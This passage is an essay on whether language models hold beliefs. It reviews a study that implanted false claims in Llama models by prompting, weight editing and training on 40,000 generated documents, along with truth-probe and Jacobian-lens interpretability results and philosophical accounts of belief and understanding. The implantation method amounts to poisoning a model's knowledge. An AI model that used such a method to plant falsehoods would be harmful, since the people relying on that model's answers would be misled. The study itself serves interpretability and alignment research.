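Another way to study belief is to change what a model has learned and see how far the change spreads. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes are usually baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true, and then tried three methods:

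- *Prompting.* They put the claim in the instructions that precede a conversation, using the most convincing of 20 versions.
- *Editing.* They changed the weights associated with particular facts, using a method called AlphaEdit.
- *Training on invented documents.* They generated 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other texts consistent with the claim, mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained the model on all of them.

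They measured what they call *belief depth* in three ways. The first was generality, meaning whether the model applied the claim in tasks that didn't mention it. For instance, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The second was robustness. They told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the error in a text that contained the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. The third was whether the model's hidden states for the claim resembled those for genuine knowledge.

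Editing did badly throughout. Prompting and document training both produced claims that the model applied widely, but prompted models often abandoned them under pressure. Most claims from document training survived, though some of the most absurd did not. Asking a trained model to reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference. In one case, the model wrote that 350°F was the common advice but still answered 450°F.

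To compare hidden states, Slocum and colleagues trained a standard truth probe on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, then applied it to questions about the implanted claims. They counted an implant as successful if the probe classified the false answer (450°F) as true and the correct one (350°F) as false. By this measure, both prompting and document training succeeded with most claims other than the most absurd.

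A stricter test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The team implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and also used 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained probes to separate true from false statements on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested them on the one left out. Without the implanted truths, a probe could succeed by detecting which statements came from generated documents.

These probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods. The exceptions were claims about recent events, implanted by training the model on documents. The probes missed all of those set after the model's original training data ended and three of the five set earlier. The misses on later events are weak evidence of implanted belief, because the model had often treated the false versions as plausible beforehand. The three earlier misses are stronger evidence, because those claims contradicted what the model had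 already learned.

A model may still believe a claim that a probe can detect. Slocum and colleagues found that one of their strict probes relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seems. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have responded to that difference.

The experiment helps with a weakness of the accuracy standard, which is that ordinary test sentences can't separate what is true from what the model has learned. Implanted falsehoods can separate the two, and the standard probe mostly classified them as true, so it wasn't tracking the facts. It may have been tracking what the model treats as true, as a probe for belief should, or what the model's most recent training texts said. The 40,000 documents changed both, so the result doesn't show which one the probe tracked.

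### From a belief to what the model says

A model could represent an answer as false and still not retract it. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) finds that models can retract wrong answers but rarely do. It reports that a model's belief about its answer, as indicated by probes, partly causes it to retract the answer or not. It also reports that this influence persists after further training, when more accurate beliefs lead to better retractions. This is evidence that models use what they represent, and it comes from a more natural setting than asking them to label sentences "true" or "false".

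Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied which parts of a hidden state a model can put into words. They mainly tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, starts from the effect of a tiny change to a hidden state on the model's final hidden states at the same position and later ones. They average this effect over positions and over 1,000 texts:

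J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h,

where h is the hidden state at a given layer. Multiplying a hidden state by J and then by the model's output weights gives a score for every token, which shows what the state tends to make the model say.

Averaging across texts separates a general tendency from an effect in one context. Suppose increasing one number in the hidden state by 0.01 raises the later score of "soccer" by 0.02 in one text and leaves it unchanged in another. The slopes are 2 and 0, so the average is 1. If increasing the number instead raised the score in one text and lowered it equally in another, the average would be 0, and the lens would give that number no weight when scoring "soccer".

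Each token in the vocabulary gets its own direction in state space. Gurnee and colleagues approximate a hidden state with a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, and call the part they can build this way its *J-space* component. This component never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in hidden states. In one test of whether it matters, they asked the model to think of a sport and then swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby". The model reported that it had thought of rugby.

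They also split other representations of the same concepts into a J-space part and a remainder, and swapped each separately.

| Test | Counted as success | Lens directions | J-space part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the item you thought of | New item among the top five outputs | 88% | 59% | 5% |
| Answer a question that needs an unstated step | New answer ranks first | 60% | 61% | 28% |

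The second test used prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model has to identify the animal as a spider, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The 28% in the last column fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the remainder from changing the J-space part in later layers, so most of the influence ran through the smaller J-space part.

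Some tasks didn't depend on the J-space in this way. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space while it read the question. When they asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

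It is hard to say which language the altered model believed the passage was in, because one representation determined what it reported and inferred, and another determined how it wrote. A test of use that measured only the model's answers would have missed the second representation. Any probe study that steers a model and then measures only one kind of behaviour has the same problem.

A word in the J-space isn't a belief either. When the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, "orange" appeared there, but the model wasn't representing any claim about oranges as true. Researchers can use the lens to find concepts, mostly ones that correspond to single tokens, and a truth probe to test whether the model represents a sentence they have chosen as true. To find a belief nobody has asked about, they would need to know both what claim the model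 represents and whether it represents that claim as true.

### Belief, acceptance and quasi-belief

Wilder observes in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that some people find it almost obvious that models have beliefs, while others consider the idea a category error. Much of the dispute is about what a belief requires besides an internal representation.

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein (the co-author of the four standards) argue that models meet much of what everyday psychology requires. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reports that Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models have internal representations on several theories of what representations are. They see direct access to a model's internal states as an advantage for finding beliefs and desires, but they regard recent evidence on whether models use these representations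 as unclear. Most theories hold that a belief must dispose its owner to act, so a representation that is never used wouldn't be enough. The steering results of Mendozza and Søgaard bear directly on whether models use their representations.

Friedman and Duede doubt that probes can fill it. They ask how a probe could distinguish belief from *acceptance*, the philosopher Michael Bratman's term for treating something as settled for practical purposes. A barrister may accept in court that a client is innocent, and reason consistently from that, without believing it. Acceptance can guide behaviour, occur across subjects and be fairly coherent, so it can meet much of the four standards. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one context to another, while acceptance changes with what is at stake. To tell them apart, Friedman and Duede would vary the evidence and the stakes separately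 and observe what the model does.

Slocum and colleagues' experiments partly support them. The standard truth probe gave similar results for prompted claims and for claims learned from documents, but the two differed greatly under argument and scrutiny. The prompted model behaved more like someone who accepts a claim for the length of a conversation. The stricter probes were better at separating implanted falsehoods from knowledge, but the researchers had to label the false claims in the probes' training data.

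One of the trained models was harder to classify. It used an inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but correctly identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. It might have accepted the law only for solving problems, or it might have had *fragmented* beliefs, meaning that different contexts bring out different beliefs. On some accounts, people also have fragmented beliefs, so the inconsistency doesn't by itself rule out belief.

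David Chalmers has proposed terms that avoid some of this dispute. A system has a *quasi-belief* that cakes bake at 450°F if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something that believes it. Interpretationists, whose view came up in connection with new names, would call this a belief, but Chalmers's term leaves open whether it is one. The model that writes 450°F into oven software and defends the figure in an argument has this quasi-belief, and we don't need a probe to establish that. The model with the odd law of gravity is still a difficult case, because no single interpretation fits everything it does.

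Chalmers has also argued for *propositional interpretability*, explaining a system's mechanisms and behaviour in terms of its attitudes to propositions, such as believing or wanting something to be the case. Ideally, researchers could record these attitudes as they changed. Truth probes and the Jacobian lens are far from this. The lens can show "spider" and "Spanish" without showing what the model takes to be true of them, and a truth probe can only assess sentences that someone supplies.

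### What would count as understanding?

A model could believe that cakes bake at 450°F without understanding baking. Accounts of understanding differ on what such a model would lack, and the experiments are more relevant to some accounts than to others.

On some accounts, understanding consists of connections between representations. Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz proposed a three-level version of this in 2025. At the first level, a model connects different appearances of the same thing in one internal feature. At the second, it connects features to represent facts about the world and keeps track of changes. At the third, it finds a principle that connects many facts, so it no longer has to store them one by one. Mechanisms inside a model can indicate each level.

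The work on the J-space offers some evidence for the first level. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the direction for one country, month, animal or number with that of another and asked the model several questions about it. Replacing "France" with "China", for example, changed the capital, the language and the continent in the model's answers. Overall, the swaps produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when their strength was doubled. They worked best for countries and badly for numbers, so the connections this method can find are uneven. The board inside Othello-GPT is better evidence for the second level, because it changes with every move.

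The result most relevant to the third level comes from Claude Opus 4.5 calculating (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers, and interventions confirmed that order. The model was working through intermediate results, but one calculation can't show whether it used a general method for each step or a large collection of memorised steps. Truth probes provide little evidence about any of the three levels, because a model could correctly mark a thousand sentences as true or false without connecting one to another.

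Other accounts treat understanding as an ability, such as explaining something, applying it in a new situation and drawing the right conclusions. On these accounts, the estimates of bakery budgets matter more than the probes, because they show the model applying a claim several steps away from where it learned it. Hidden states still help to explain the ability and predict where it will fail. For instance, when Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning that it didn't write out. The physics model has only part of the ability, since it can calculate with a law of gravity but doesn't consistently identify the law as false.

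Some philosophers think that understanding also requires conscious experience, a view that gives the Chinese room much of its appeal. Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the *global workspace*, a theory on which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of its own research, explains that people can describe such information, control it and reason with it deliberately. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the theory. Their commentary on the results, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), describes several close similarities between the J-space and the human workspace.

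In the brain, the workspace sends information back through recurrent loops, but within a single pass through a language model, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. It is also unclear whether concepts compete to enter the J-space as sharply as they seem to in people.

Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences. Their evidence is about *access*, meaning which information a system can report and reason with, and philosophers disagree about how access relates to experience. The four standards for belief don't help determine whether the model has experiences, because a system could meet all of them whether or not it experienced anything.
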